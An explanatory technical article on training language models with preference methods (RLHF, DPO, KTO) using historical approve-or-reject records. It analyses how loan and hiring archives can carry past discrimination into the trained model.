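# Learning preferences from approve-or-reject records, and the risk of encoding historical bias

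## Approve-or-reject records as training data

Preference optimisation methods train a language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, on responses marked as good or bad. The marks may show which of two responses was chosen, or give each response its own yes or no. Developers use these methods mainly to make chatbots more helpful, and the marks usually come from people paid to compare a model's answers, or from another AI model used in their place. Lambert (2025), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, estimates that collecting human marks well costs hundreds of thousands of dollars, sometimes millions.

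Banks, employers and government offices hold archives of decisions that look almost the same as the labels paid judges produce. A lender's files record whether each loan application was approved or refused, and an employer's files record whether each CV led to a job offer or a rejection. For anyone who wants a model to screen loan applications, the obvious shortcut is to train on the archive instead of hiring judges.

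Some past loan decisions were unfair, and a model that learns to prefer what loan officers preferred may learn their unfairness along with their expertise. Whether it does, and how badly, depends on how the training works and on what each approve-or-reject mark records.

### A language model as a policy

A language model takes a piece of text, the prompt, and assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. Multiplying the probabilities of a response's tokens gives the probability of the whole response. The model is therefore a probability distribution over responses y given a prompt x, written π(y | x). Researchers call this distribution the policy, a term from reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial which actions earn reward.

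A model that can only answer "Approve" or "Reject" to a loan file has a much simpler policy than a chatbot, which has more possible responses than anyone could list. The loan model's whole policy for a given file is described by one number, π("Approve" | file), which is the probability that it approves the file. If this probability is 0.7, the model would approve the file about seventy times in a hundred samples.

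After its initial training on web text, a model only continues the text it is given. In Lambert's example, a model given the prompt "What is the capital of France?" may well continue with a question about the capital of Germany. Developers usually address this first with supervised fine-tuning (SFT). They collect prompts with good responses and train the model to make those responses more probable by minimising −log π(y | x) over the collection. The model learns to imitate the good responses, but the training data contain no bad ones to show what it should avoid.

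### From comparisons to rewards

People find it much easier to tell which of two answers is better than to write a good answer themselves, and this is the main reason preference data exist. To turn comparisons into something a computer can optimise, most methods start from the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons that is much older than language models. It supposes that each response has a hidden score r, and that the chance of a judge preferring response a to response b depends only on the difference between their scores:

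P(a preferred to b) = σ(r(a) − r(b)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If two responses have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. A lead of one point raises the chance to about 73%, and a lead of three points raises it to about 95%. Because the formula gives a probability, it allows for an inconsistent judge. Adding ten points to every score doesn't change these probabilities, so a response with a high score is better than its rivals but not necessarily good.

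Developers train a second network, the reward model, to estimate the hidden scores. It is usually a language model with a small extra layer that outputs one number instead of text. It learns from preference pairs, each of which contains two responses to the same prompt, one marked chosen and the other rejected. For each pair, training reduces the loss −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), which shrinks as the chosen response's score rises relative to the rejected one's.

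Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) puts these pieces together. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper behind OpenAI's InstructGPT, set out the recipe that ChatGPT later followed. It has three stages:

1. Fine-tune a pretrained model on example responses (SFT).
2. Collect comparisons between responses and fit a reward model to them.
3. Let the model write new responses, score them with the reward model, and use a reinforcement learning algorithm to make high-scoring responses more probable.

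The datasets were small by later standards. Lambert gives roughly 10,000 examples for the first stage, 33,000 prompts for the second and 31,000 for the third. Even so, human raters preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

In the third stage the policy π tries to maximise

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π, π_ref)

E[r(x, y)] is the average score of the policy's own responses. The second term penalizes drift from the reference model π_ref, a frozen copy of the model after SFT. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far apart two distributions are. Here it is the average of log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) over the policy's own responses, and it is zero when the two models agree exactly. If the reference model would approve a loan file half the time, a policy that approves it 70% of the time has a divergence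 of about 0.08, and one that approves it 99% of the time has a divergence of about 0.64.

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give two reasons for penalising drift from the reference model. The reward model is accurate only on text resembling its training data, so a policy that drifts far enough will get high scores that mean nothing. The penalty also preserves variety, since without it the policy might collapse onto a single high-scoring answer. The setting β controls the strength of the penalty. With a large β the policy barely moves from the reference model, as Lambert explains in *Lecture 6* of his course, while a small β leaves it free to increase its reward and to over-optimise.

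By late 2026, RLHF is only one part of how developers finish a model. Lambert places it beside SFT and a newer kind of reinforcement learning that rewards answers a program can check, such as solutions to mathematical problems. Developers also have simpler ways to learn from preferences. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), introduced by Rafailov and colleagues, pursues the same objective as RLHF without a separate reward model. Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO) and Binary Classifier Optimization (BCO) also drop paired comparisons and learn from single responses marked good or bad, which makes an old archive of approve-or-reject records look like ready-made training data.

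### Three ways to convert an archive

According to Hugging Face's *Dataset formats and types*, the guide to TRL, a widely used open-source training library, the DPO trainer requires a prompt, a chosen response and a rejected response. The BCO trainer requires a prompt, one response and a true-or-false label. The KTO trainer accepts both layouts. A past decision can fit these layouts in three ways.

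| What serves as the response | Prompt | Response and mark |
|---|---|---|
| The decision | A loan application the lender approved | "Approve" is chosen, "Reject" is rejected |
| The item | A job advert | The hired applicant's CV is chosen, a refused applicant's CV is rejected |
| A single output | A loan application | "Approve", marked true or false |

Using the decision as the response is the most mechanical of these. A short script can turn each row of the archive into one preference pair. Awkwardly, for a refused applicant, "Reject" is the chosen response and "Approve" is the rejected one. Nobody wrote the rejected response or compared it with the chosen one. The script fills it in as the opposite of the officer's decision, so the pair contains the same information as the original yes or no.

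In *LLMs for Explainable Business Decision-Making*, Cheng, Wang and Ghose (2026) trained a small open model, Qwen3-4B, to decide mortgage applications and explain its decisions. From the public register of applications that US lenders file under the Home Mortgage Disclosure Act, they took the more than one million 2024 applications that lenders had approved or denied, and removed race, ethnicity and sex. They used reinforcement learning rather than DPO, but with the same signal, since the model received a reward of 1 when its decision matched the lender's and 0 when it did not. On applications it had not seen, the trained model scored 0.897 on F1, a standard accuracy measure that runs from 0 to 1, compared with 0.723 for the untrained model and 0.730 for OpenAI's GPT-5.

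These large gains measure agreement with the lenders, because Cheng and colleagues treat the lender's decision as the ground truth. A model could get a perfect score by reproducing every mistake the lenders made. Lenders had approved about 75% of the applications, but the researchers repeated denied cases until approvals and denials were equal in number, so the training data does not preserve the lenders' overall approval rate.

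The second conversion treats the item being judged as the response. For a given job advert, the CV of the person hired is preferred to the CV of someone rejected, so an advert with one hire and fifty rejections gives fifty pairs. *RankPO* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system of this kind, with academic job adverts as prompts, researchers' profiles as responses and a training loss adapted from DPO. However, its preferences came from AI annotation rather than from hiring records.

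In *Generative Job Recommendations with Large Language Model*, Zheng, Qiu and colleagues (2023) used recruiters' real decisions from the Chinese recruitment platform BOSS Zhipin. Each prompt was a job seeker's CV, the chosen response was a job that had ended in a match, and the rejected response was a job for which the recruiter had turned the same person down. They fitted a reward model to these pairs, then used reinforcement learning to train a language model that writes a description of a suitable job for each CV. The sample CV in their paper opens with the candidate's age and sex. If either influenced recruiters' decisions, the reward model could have learned that bias from the pairs.

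Item pairs suit hiring better than lending. Applicants for one vacancy compete, so choosing one of them is a comparison, even if an unfair one. A loan officer usually judges each application separately, so pairing an approved borrower with a refused one creates a comparison that nobody made, perhaps between files that different officers read in different years. Even a real comparison is only relative, and the runner-up for a popular job may have been excellent. Hugging Face warns that the chosen and rejected responses in a pair can both be good or both be bad, so it is a mistake to split pairs into single examples without checking them.

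The remaining option is to train on single outputs, each with a single mark. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024) designed *KTO* for this kind of signal, arguing that it is more abundant, cheaper and faster to collect than pairs. A lender could use the application as the prompt and "Approve" as the response, then label the response true if the officer approved the application and false if the officer refused it. This format fits even better when the archive holds written work, such as credit memos that a supervisor signed or sent back, because these methods were built to learn from judgements of text.

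### What the mark records

These are all outcome labels, which are yes-or-no marks attached to a past case or a model's output. They can record very different things.

A decision label records what a person or institution decided, such as a bank's refusal of a loan, while a result label records what happened afterwards, such as whether a borrower repaid. Baumann (2025), in *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning*, uses D for the decision and Y for the outcome that the decision-maker cares about, such as repayment or job performance. Y is unknown when the decision is due, so it has to be predicted. D is at best an informed guess about Y, and it also reflects the rules in force at the time and the decision-maker's mood and prejudices.

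When a user clicks thumbs-down under a chatbot's answer, the user is judging text that the model itself has just produced. Lambert reports that preference data work best when they come from the model being trained or a close relative of it, because models write differently and the comparisons then cover the mistakes that this model tends to make. A loan officer who refused an applicant in 2009 was judging a person, but once someone converts the archive into training data, the refusal and the thumbs-down are both recorded as "false" in the same column.

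### A lender with two groups of applicants

Suppose a lender has an archive of 2,000 loan applications, half from group A and half from group B. The same share of each group would have repaid a loan, but the lender's officers approved 60% of group A and 40% of group B. The archive therefore contains 600 approvals and 400 rejections for group A, and 400 approvals and 600 rejections for group B.

Suppose someone fits a Bradley-Terry reward model to the archive, using the decision as the response, and nothing in the files helps predict the decisions except group membership or a detail that reveals it, such as a postcode. The best-fitting scores put "Approve" about 0.41 points ahead of "Reject" for group A, since σ(0.41) is roughly 0.6, and 0.41 points behind for group B. The reward therefore encodes how the officers treated the two groups, and its calculation doesn't involve creditworthiness.

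Three problems can affect an archive like this one, and people often call them all "biased data". Suresh and Guttag (2019), in *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning*, object to that phrase because the problems it covers have different causes and need different solutions.

**Historical bias** is past unequal treatment or conditions that even accurate records reproduce. Suppose instead that employers had long kept group B out of well-paid work. Its members would have less savings, and more of them really would miss payments. An accurate record of repayments would show this gap, and cleaning the data would not remove it because there would be no errors to correct. The lender would still have to decide how far to act on a difference that past injustice produced, which is a question of values.

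**Label bias** is a systematic difference, varying by group, between the recorded label and the quality it is meant to measure. Suresh and Guttag classify it as a kind of measurement bias. In the original example, someone who reads "refused" as "would not have repaid" will be wrong more often about group B, which has 200 extra refusals that repayment cannot explain. Label bias therefore depends on what the label is used for. The archive is a perfect record of what the officers did, and is biased only when someone uses it to measure creditworthiness.

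More data of the same kind will not fix this. Suresh and Guttag describe two imaginary engineers. One has a smile detector that often misses women's smiles, and she fixes it by collecting more photographs of women. Her colleague has a model that rates female job candidates too low, so he copies her and collects many more women's files. His model doesn't improve, because the same human assessors produced the ratings in the new files.

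**Selective labels** are outcomes known only for the cases a past decision-maker approved. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova, 2018) describes this problem. The lender in the example can look up whether its 600 approved applicants from group A and its 400 from group B repaid. It does not know whether the 1,000 applicants it refused would have repaid, and more of them came from group B than from group A.

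*Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) points out that lenders can observe a default only if they approved the loan and the applicant accepted its terms. The approved borrowers may also differ from the refused ones in ways the files don't record. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) covers the case where the human decision-maker saw something that wasn't recorded, as a loan officer might in an interview. Two applicants with identical files may then have had quite different chances of repaying, and the officer may have had a good or bad reason for treating them differently. Switching from decision labels to result labels therefore stops the model from training directly on the officers' verdicts, but the officers still influence the data because they chose whose results the lender could see.

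### Four views on using the archive

Researchers disagree about what developers should do with such records. Some argue that yes-or-no labels are plentiful and cheap, that methods now exist to learn from them directly, and that leaving them unused would be wasteful. Others argue that a model trained on past decisions will pass on past discrimination, whatever its developers intend. A third group answers that biased records need not produce a biased model if developers understand how the bias arose and account for it in training. A fourth considers old decisions the wrong training material and thinks developers should pay for new human judgements of the model's own outputs instead.

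## How direct preference optimisation learns from pairs

Which of these views is right depends partly on what a model learns from a record during training. DPO is a good place to start because one short formula determines everything it learns from a pair. Rafailov and colleagues used the fact that a short calculation gives the best policy for any reward. Reversing the calculation gives the reward for which a given policy would be best, so a developer can fit the policy directly to the comparisons without a reward model.

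### From the RLHF objective to a loss on pairs

Suppose someone already knows the reward r(x, y). For a given prompt x, RLHF looks for the policy π that maximises

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π, π_ref)

Writing out the KL term and dividing by −β turns this into the task of minimising

E[log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) − r(x, y)/β]

where the average runs over the policy's own responses. The two terms combine into a single logarithm, with π(y | x) on top and π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) underneath. The expression underneath is nearly a probability distribution, except that it doesn't sum to one over all responses. Dividing it by its total, which Rafailov and colleagues write as Z(x), fixes this and gives a proper distribution:

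π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

The quantity to minimise is now KL(π, π*) − log Z(x). Z(x) does not depend on π, so only the KL term matters. That term reaches its minimum of zero when π equals π*, so π* is the best policy.

For example, suppose the reference model assigns three replies probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and their rewards are 0, 1 and 2. With β = 1, the exponential multiplies these probabilities by 1, 2.72 and 7.39. Dividing the results by their total, about 2.79, gives the best policy's probabilities, which are 0.18, 0.29 and 0.53. Lowering β to 0.5 moves the best policy further from the reference model and raises the third reply's probability to 0.80.

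This is little use for a chatbot as it stands, because Z(x) is a sum over every response the model could possibly write. But taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward in terms of the policy:

r(x, y) = β log(π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) + β log Z(x)

The Bradley-Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards. Both responses in a pair answer the same prompt, so they have the same Z(x), and it cancels:

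P(a preferred to b) = σ(β log(π*(a | x) / π_ref(a | x)) − β log(π*(b | x) / π_ref(b | x)))

In the example with β = 1, comparing the third reply with the first gives log(0.53/0.2) − log(0.18/0.5), which comes to 2, the difference between their rewards.

The last step is to put the policy in training, π, in place of the unknown π* and make the recorded choices as probable as possible. That gives the DPO loss for one pair:

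−log σ(β log(π(chosen | x) / π_ref(chosen | x)) − β log(π(rejected | x) / π_ref(rejected | x)))

The DPO loss has the same form as the reward-model loss, with β log(π / π_ref) replacing the score. Rafailov and colleagues call this term the implicit reward. In theory, minimising the loss gives the same policy as RLHF, provided that judges' choices follow the Bradley-Terry model.

Any part of the reward that depends only on the prompt cancels, as Z(x) does. Rafailov and colleagues prove that adding such a term changes neither the predicted choices nor the best policy. For a loan file, DPO can therefore learn only how much higher the reward is for "Approve" than for "Reject", not how good the applicant is in general.

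### What one training step does

Training repeatedly nudges the model's parameters in whatever direction shrinks the loss. For DPO, the nudge from one pair is proportional to

β · σ(r̂(rejected) − r̂(chosen)) · [∇ log π(chosen) − ∇ log π(rejected)]

where r̂ is the implicit reward and ∇ log π means the direction that makes a response more probable. The bracket therefore pushes the chosen response up and the rejected response down.

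The σ term in front sets the size of each pair's update. Before training, the policy and the reference model are identical, so both implicit rewards are zero and every pair gets a weight of 0.5. If the chosen response's implicit reward is three points higher than the rejected one's, the weight drops to about 0.05, and if it is three points lower, the weight rises to about 0.95. Training therefore concentrates on the pairs that the model still ranks wrongly. Rafailov and colleagues also tried raising the probability of chosen responses and lowering that of rejected ones without this weighting. Given Reddit posts to summarise, the resulting model wrote the word "when" over and over.

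When the data come from an archive, the weighting can emphasise unjustified decisions. Suppose a loan officer refused a strong applicant for no good reason, and the model has learned from similar files to favour approval. The weighting treats any disagreement with the record as the model's mistake, so this file gets more weight than refusals the model already predicts.

### When the only answers are "Approve" and "Reject"

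The loss becomes much simpler for a loan model with two possible answers. Let p be the policy's probability of approving a file and q the reference model's. The probabilities of rejecting it are then 1 − p and 1 − q. For a file the officer approved, the expression inside σ is

β[log(p/q) − log((1 − p)/(1 − q))] = β[logit(p) − logit(q)]

where logit(p) = log(p/(1 − p)), also called the log-odds. The loss is

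−log σ(β[logit(p) − logit(q)])

For a file the officer refused, the sign inside σ flips.

This is logistic regression, the standard statistical method for predicting a yes-or-no outcome, which here is the officer's past decision. The reference model provides an offset, a fixed amount attached to each file that training cannot change. Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer*, the guide to its open-source implementation, also describes the standard DPO loss as fitting a logistic regression. DPO on an archive in this format is therefore a complicated way to predict what the officers did. A language model can read free text that an ordinary credit-scoring model can't, but no term in the loss measures whether the officer was right.

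The offset also makes the loss measure movement away from the reference model, regardless of the starting approval rate. If the reference model approves one file 80% of the time and another 20%, both start with the same loss, and an officer's approval initially pushes up the log-odds of approval equally for both.

Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025) prove in *What Matters in Data for DPO?* that a response's probability rises if the data favour it more often than the current model predicts, and falls if they favour it less often. In the two-group lender example, the prediction starts at 50% for everyone, but the officers approved 60% of group A and 40% of group B. The first training steps therefore raise the approval probability for group A and lower it for group B.

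β affects how far training moves the policy towards the recorded decisions. For an approved file that the reference model approves half the time, with β = 0.1, the loss starts at 0.69. It is still 0.65 when the policy approves the file 70% of the time, and 0.49 at 99%. The loss therefore keeps falling as the policy becomes more confident, even when it is already nearly certain. Only refusals of similar files counteract this, so a small β can raise approval rates above the officers' own.

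### What the data must contain

*Preference Robustness for DPO with Applications to Public Health* (2025) describes the process that is supposed to generate DPO's data. A prompt is drawn from a distribution, a policy writes two responses to it independently of each other, and a judge picks one with a probability that depends on the prompt and both responses. An archive of decisions departs from this process in several ways.

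Both responses must answer the same prompt, because otherwise the two Z(x) terms don't cancel. An "Approve" from one applicant's file and a "Reject" from another's therefore can't form a pair. An employer can meet the requirement by using the job advert as the prompt and CVs as the responses, but DPO then trains the model to write CVs like those of the people hired. To rank real applicants, the employer would have to score their CVs with the implicit reward and ignore any text the model generates.

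The label must also depend on the response. "Repaid" describes the borrower, and a bonus that depends only on the borrower's file would cancel out of the loss, just as Z(x) does. To use result labels, a developer has to turn them into preferences between responses, for instance by making "Approve" the chosen response for everyone who repaid and "Reject" the chosen response for everyone who defaulted.

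Finally, the pairs must cover the kinds of response the model will produce. Rafailov and colleagues ensure this by having the reference model write the responses. In one experiment, it wrote four continuations for each of 25,000 openings of film reviews, which gave six pairs per opening. If the responses come from elsewhere, Rafailov and colleagues advise first fine-tuning the reference model on the chosen responses, so that it more closely resembles the source of the data.

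Pan and colleagues prove that if a good response never appears in the data, DPO leaves its probability unchanged, however low the loss gets. This is an idealisation. In a real network, responses share parameters and their probabilities must sum to one, so the missing response's probability will still change, but the data contain no signal to move it in the right direction. "Approve" and "Reject" cover everything a one-word loan model can answer, but they offer no guidance to a model that might also propose a smaller loan or ask for a missing payslip.

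### Inventing the losing response

Filling in the opposite of the officer's decision takes no effort, which makes it easy to overlook how much it assumes.

Direct preference optimisation assumes that the loan officer weighed "Approve" against "Reject" and preferred one. Some officers did, but others applied an income cut-off or had used up the month's lending budget, and never considered the application on its merits. The method also assumes that these were the only two options. If an officer rejected an application but would have lent half the amount, the pair still records only a preference for "Reject" over "Approve".

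The Bradley-Terry model allows for noise, so it can tolerate a few arbitrary decisions. But each file got only one decision, and a near-miss looks the same in the data as a hopeless case. The model can estimate how strong the preference was only by comparing similar files. If the officers were consistently harsher on group B, their harshness appears in those comparisons as a real preference.

*When Data is the Algorithm* (2025), a study of preference datasets, explains that DPO's updates push the policy towards worse responses when the labels favour the worse response more often than the better one. Its remedy is to remove pairs in which the rejected response has the higher reward score. A lender could do the same only if it had an independent measure of which decisions were right, and it would then have little need for the officers' decisions. Hugging Face's trainer offers a "robust" loss,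 for which the developer specifies how often labels are flipped. A single flip rate suits random errors but not label bias, because the rate of biased labels differs by group.

Pan and colleagues derive a formula for the policy that DPO produces, assuming that the chosen and rejected responses vary independently. In a pair constructed from approve-or-reject data, each response completely determines the other, so the formula does not apply. Using it anyway would double the shift in log-odds.

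### Which half of the pair matters

Two studies from 2025 seem to reach opposite conclusions about how much one half of each pair contributes when that half is made up.

Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025) argue in *Rethinking DPO* that the rejected response dominates training. The loss depends only on the ratio between the two responses' probabilities, so halving the rejected response's probability reduces the loss exactly as much as doubling the chosen one's. If the reference model gives the chosen response a probability of 0.4 and the rejected response 0.1, as in one of the paper's illustrations, the chosen response's probability can rise at most 2.5-fold, to 1, while the rejected one's can keep halving indefinitely.

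The model can lower the loss while becoming less likely to give the chosen response. If the probability of the chosen response falls from 0.4 to 0.2 and that of the rejected one falls from 0.1 to 0.01, the ratio between them rises from 4 to 20, which lowers the loss. The total probability of all other responses, which nobody labelled, rises from 0.5 to 0.79.

Cho and colleagues saw this happen when they trained a small version of Qwen, with half a billion parameters, for 100 passes over 1% of UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset. The probabilities of both the chosen and rejected responses fell, with the rejected one falling faster. They used far more repetition than normal training involves in order to make the effect visible. However, Hugging Face also tells users that DPO typically works by suppressing rejected responses rather than by promoting chosen ones.

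The proposed fix, Bounded-DPO, replaces the rejected response's probability in the loss with a blend of the policy's and the reference model's probabilities, which limits how much the policy can lower the loss by driving its own probability to zero. On IFEval, a test of following instructions, this raised the small model's score from 25.25 to 27.15 and a 7-billion-parameter model's from 72.73 to 74.28. On grade-school mathematics problems, the small model improved from 27.45% to 29.95%. The gains are modest and come from one run per configuration, so the evidence that the flaw exists is stronger than the evidence that it does much harm to performance.

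Pan and colleagues asked instead how much the finished model improves when the data improve. They started from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that had been through SFT. For each prompt they collected five responses, which a separate reward model ranked. They then held one half of the pair fixed and varied the other. The scores below come from the length-corrected version of AlpacaEval 2, a chatbot benchmark. The starting model scored 12.7.

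| Change to the training pairs | UltraFeedback (41,633 prompts) | Open Assistant 2 (4,603 prompts) |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen response improves from "low" to "best"; rejected stays "worst" | 25.8 to 36.5 | 15.2 to 20.9 |
| Rejected response worsens from "high" to "worst"; chosen stays "best" | 33.6 to 36.5 | 19.6 to 20.9 |

Improving the chosen response mattered about four times as much as worsening the rejected one. But improving the chosen response also widens the gap within each pair, which might have explained the result. Pan and colleagues therefore built further datasets to separate the two effects. Improving the chosen responses while holding the gap roughly constant added 8.7 points when the gap was large and 7.1 when it was small. Widening the gap while keeping the chosen responses identical added only 1.4 and 0.8 points. The pattern is much weaker on other benchmarks. Pan and colleagues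 report that scores rise universally as the chosen responses improve, but on UltraFeedback the mathematics scores fell from 79.3 to 78.6 before rising to 80.4.

In another experiment, the chosen responses stayed fixed while the model being trained kept generating new rejected ones. The result was almost the same as plain SFT on the chosen responses, at 37.6 against 35.8 on UltraFeedback and 19.0 against 18.7 on Open Assistant 2. This is because when training lowers the probability of responses sampled from the model's own current distribution, those updates roughly cancel on average, leaving only the updates that raise the probability of the chosen response.

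I don't think these findings conflict.

Cho and colleagues measured which probabilities change during training, while Pan and colleagues measured which data produce a better chatbot. The rejected response can cause most of the change in probabilities even if the choice of poor response makes little difference to the chatbot's quality. The settings also differ. The downward pushes on probabilities cancel when the rejected responses are fresh, but build up over 100 passes through the same few pairs.

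An archive is closer to the setting that Cho and colleagues studied, because its pairs never change. If the model can answer only "Approve" or "Reject", the probabilities of both answers cannot fall together, since lowering one raises the other by the same amount. They can both fall if the model is free to write other text. A loan model could then reduce its loss while making both words less likely and shifting probability to answers that no officer gave.

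Pan and colleagues argue that the quality of the chosen responses limits how good the trained model can become. They tested chatbots rather than loan decisions, but the result is a concern for anyone training on a loan archive, where the chosen response is always whatever the officer decided. If that decision was bad, constructing better rejected responses would not correct it.

### DPO as a product in 2026

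Developers with their own hardware can run DPO through Hugging Face's trainer, which uses the starting model as the reference unless they supply another. Several companies also sell DPO as a service. AWS's *DPO* guide requires both responses in a pair to share the same prompt and advises that they differ meaningfully in quality. The guide limits β to between 0.001 and 0.1, the low end of the scale, where the trained model can drift furthest from the reference.

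Google offers DPO for Gemini 2.5 Flash and Flash-Lite, according to *Preference tuning now available for Gemini 2.5 Flash models on Vertex AI*. Google Cloud's *Prepare preference tuning data for Gemini models* mentions thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback as a possible source of preferences, but each training example still needs a pair of responses. Together AI, which hosts open models, recommends DPO for refining a model that already works.

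Google Cloud's *About preference tuning for Gemini models* strongly recommends supervised fine-tuning on the preferred responses before DPO, and OpenAI's DPO guide gives similar advice. This is sensible for a chatbot, but a model fine-tuned on a loan archive learns to imitate the loan officers before DPO starts, so both the reference model and the preference pairs reflect the officers' habits.

OpenAI is closing its fine-tuning service, which supported DPO on three models from the GPT-4.1 family, with β from 0 to 2. On 7 May 2026 it closed fine-tuning to organisations that had never used it, and on 2 July to those that had not run a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. The remaining customers cannot start new training jobs from 6 January 2027. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini shut down eight days later, along with all fine-tuned versions of them. OpenAI's *Deprecations* page listed 23 October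 2026 as the shutdown date for the third model, GPT-4.1 nano.

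## The case for learning from single yes-or-no labels

DPO needs a rejected response for every chosen one. A decision archive doesn't contain these pairs, so a script has to generate the rejected responses. Supporters of single-label training would skip that step. They think one output with one verdict is already good training data, and that developers who insist on pairs waste most of the world's feedback.

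Contextual AI, which builds custom language models for businesses and helped develop KTO, makes the commercial version of this argument. In *Better, Cheaper, Faster LLM Alignment with KTO*, Ethayarajh argues that since DPO has made training simple, the remaining obstacle for most companies is data. Public preference datasets are few and generic, and a company that wants to know which of two answers better assesses the Italian economy has to pay a professional to compare them. But every company has records of its dealings with customers, and it can mark each one as desirable or undesirable, for example according to whether a sale was made.

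"Sale made" is a noisy result label because a sale depends on the price and the customer's needs as well as on what a model wrote. KTO's designers accepted that single labels would be a weaker signal than comparisons, and hoped to compensate by collecting more of them. Faye, Azzag and Lebbah (2025), in *Value-Free Policy Optimization via Reward Partitioning*, add that comparisons are getting more expensive. As models improve, the difference between two good answers becomes subtler, so developers need better-qualified people to spot it.

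### How KTO scores a single response

KTO takes its name from Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, whose prospect theory describes how people judge uncertain outcomes. People compare an outcome z with a reference point z0, and care more about falling below it than about rising above it. From experiments with monetary gambles, Tversky and Kahneman fitted this value function in 1992:

v(z) = (z − z0)^0.88 if z is at or above z0

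v(z) = −2.25 · (z0 − z)^0.88 if z is below z0

With these numbers, which are medians across people, a gain of $100 has a value of about 58 and a loss of $100 about −129. The exponent makes each additional dollar matter less, so a gain of $200 has a value of about 106, less than twice 58.

Ethayarajh and colleagues put a response's log-ratio in place of the money:

r = log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x))

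This is positive if training has made the response more probable than it was under the reference model. The exponent made training numerically unstable, so they replaced the power function with σ, which also flattens out at both ends:

v = λ_D · σ(β(r − z0)) for a response marked good

v = λ_U · σ(β(z0 − r)) for a response marked bad

The loss is λ_D − v for a good example and λ_U − v for a bad one. The weights λ_D and λ_U set how much good and bad examples count, and both are 1 by default. Minimizing the loss pushes the log-ratio of good responses above z0 and the log-ratio of bad responses below it. A larger β makes σ flatten sooner, which in practice limits drift from the reference model, much as it does in DPO.

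DPO compares the chosen response with the rejected one. KTO has no paired response, so it compares each response's log-ratio with the average log-ratio of everything the policy might write for that prompt. This average, written z0, is the KL divergence between the policy and the reference model. If training made good responses more likely only by making all polite text more likely, the KL divergence would rise too and cancel the gain, so the model has to learn what specifically distinguishes the good responses.

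Computing z0 exactly would mean sampling new responses throughout training, which is slow. KTO instead takes a small batch of examples and pairs each prompt with the next prompt's response. It averages the log-ratios of these mismatched pairs and replaces a negative average with zero. If four mismatched pairs have log-ratios of 0.6, −0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, then z0 is 0.3. With β = 0.1, a good response with a log-ratio of 2.3 has a value of σ(0.2), or about 0.55. Ethayarajh and colleagues avoid the matched responses because people often picked those for being especially good or bad, which gives them extreme log-ratios.

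If every response in a loan archive is the word "Approve", shifting the responses, as the shortcut does, changes nothing, and z0 becomes the average rise in the log-probability of "Approve" across the files in the batch. KTO then compares approving this applicant with approving other applicants, whereas DPO compares it with rejecting the same applicant.

KTO needs little beyond a prompt and a labelled response. The trainer must process more than one example at a time to form the mismatched pairs, and Hugging Face's guide, *KTO Trainer*, recommends batches of at least four because smaller ones give poor estimates of z0. In theory the data should contain both good and bad examples, though some users have trained successfully on only one kind. Ethayarajh and colleagues trained on good examples alone with a small β and got results similar to plain SFT, so an employer that kept only the CVs of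 people it hired may gain little by using KTO instead of SFT.

### One approval for every ten refusals

Archives are often lopsided. Popular employers reject most applicants, and a model trained on the raw records would learn mainly from rejections. Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend choosing the weights so that

λ_D · n_D / (λ_U · n_U) is between 1 and 1.5

where n_D and n_U are the numbers of good and bad examples. Suppose an employer has 1,000 approvals and 10,000 refusals. With λ_U = 1, the rule gives a λ_D between 10 and 15. At 10, the approvals count for as much in total as the refusals, and at 15 they count for half as much again. Hugging Face gives a narrower range, from 1:1 to 4:3, which would cap λ_D at about 13.3.

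The rule comes from trial and error on chatbot benchmarks, where producing good answers matters more than avoiding bad ones. For tasks such as preventing toxic output, Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest giving the bad examples more total weight. A lender that worries more about defaults than about lost customers might do the same.

Either way, the weights discard the archive's overall approval rate but leave differences between groups in place. The lender with two groups of applicants has 1,000 approvals and 1,000 refusals in total, so setting both weights to 1 satisfies the rule, even though the officers approved 60% of group A and 40% of group B.

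### The 2024 experiments

The original evidence for KTO comes from models several generations old. Ethayarajh and colleagues mostly used public preference datasets and split each pair into two single examples, so that KTO and DPO learned from the same text.

The most striking result came from training Zephyr-β-SFT, a fine-tuned version of the 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, for one pass through UltraFeedback. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, the model scored 39.0 before preference training, 40.0 after DPO and 53.5 after KTO. KTO also scored higher than DPO on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks (52.6 to 44.1), and slightly higher on general knowledge (58.6 to 58.2). DPO scored higher on TyDi QA, a test of question answering in several languages (36.5 to 31.2).

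KTO may benefit from split pairs because they include both responses to every prompt, which an archive would not provide. Ethayarajh and colleagues therefore kept only one response per prompt. This halved the data, but the model still scored 50.0 on GSM8K. They repeated the test with Mistral-7B on the OpenAssistant dataset, where keeping one response per prompt removed 72% of the data. GPT-4 preferred the trained model's answer to the dataset's own answer 63.1% of the time, compared with 65.2% for KTO on all the data and 60.0% for DPO. The margins of error are nearly four points, so these GPT-4 ratings don't clearly separate the methods. Human raters saw a bigger difference between DPO and KTO on all the data. They preferred the DPO model's answer 62.1% of the time and the KTO model's answer 72.9% of the time, in 214 comparisons each.

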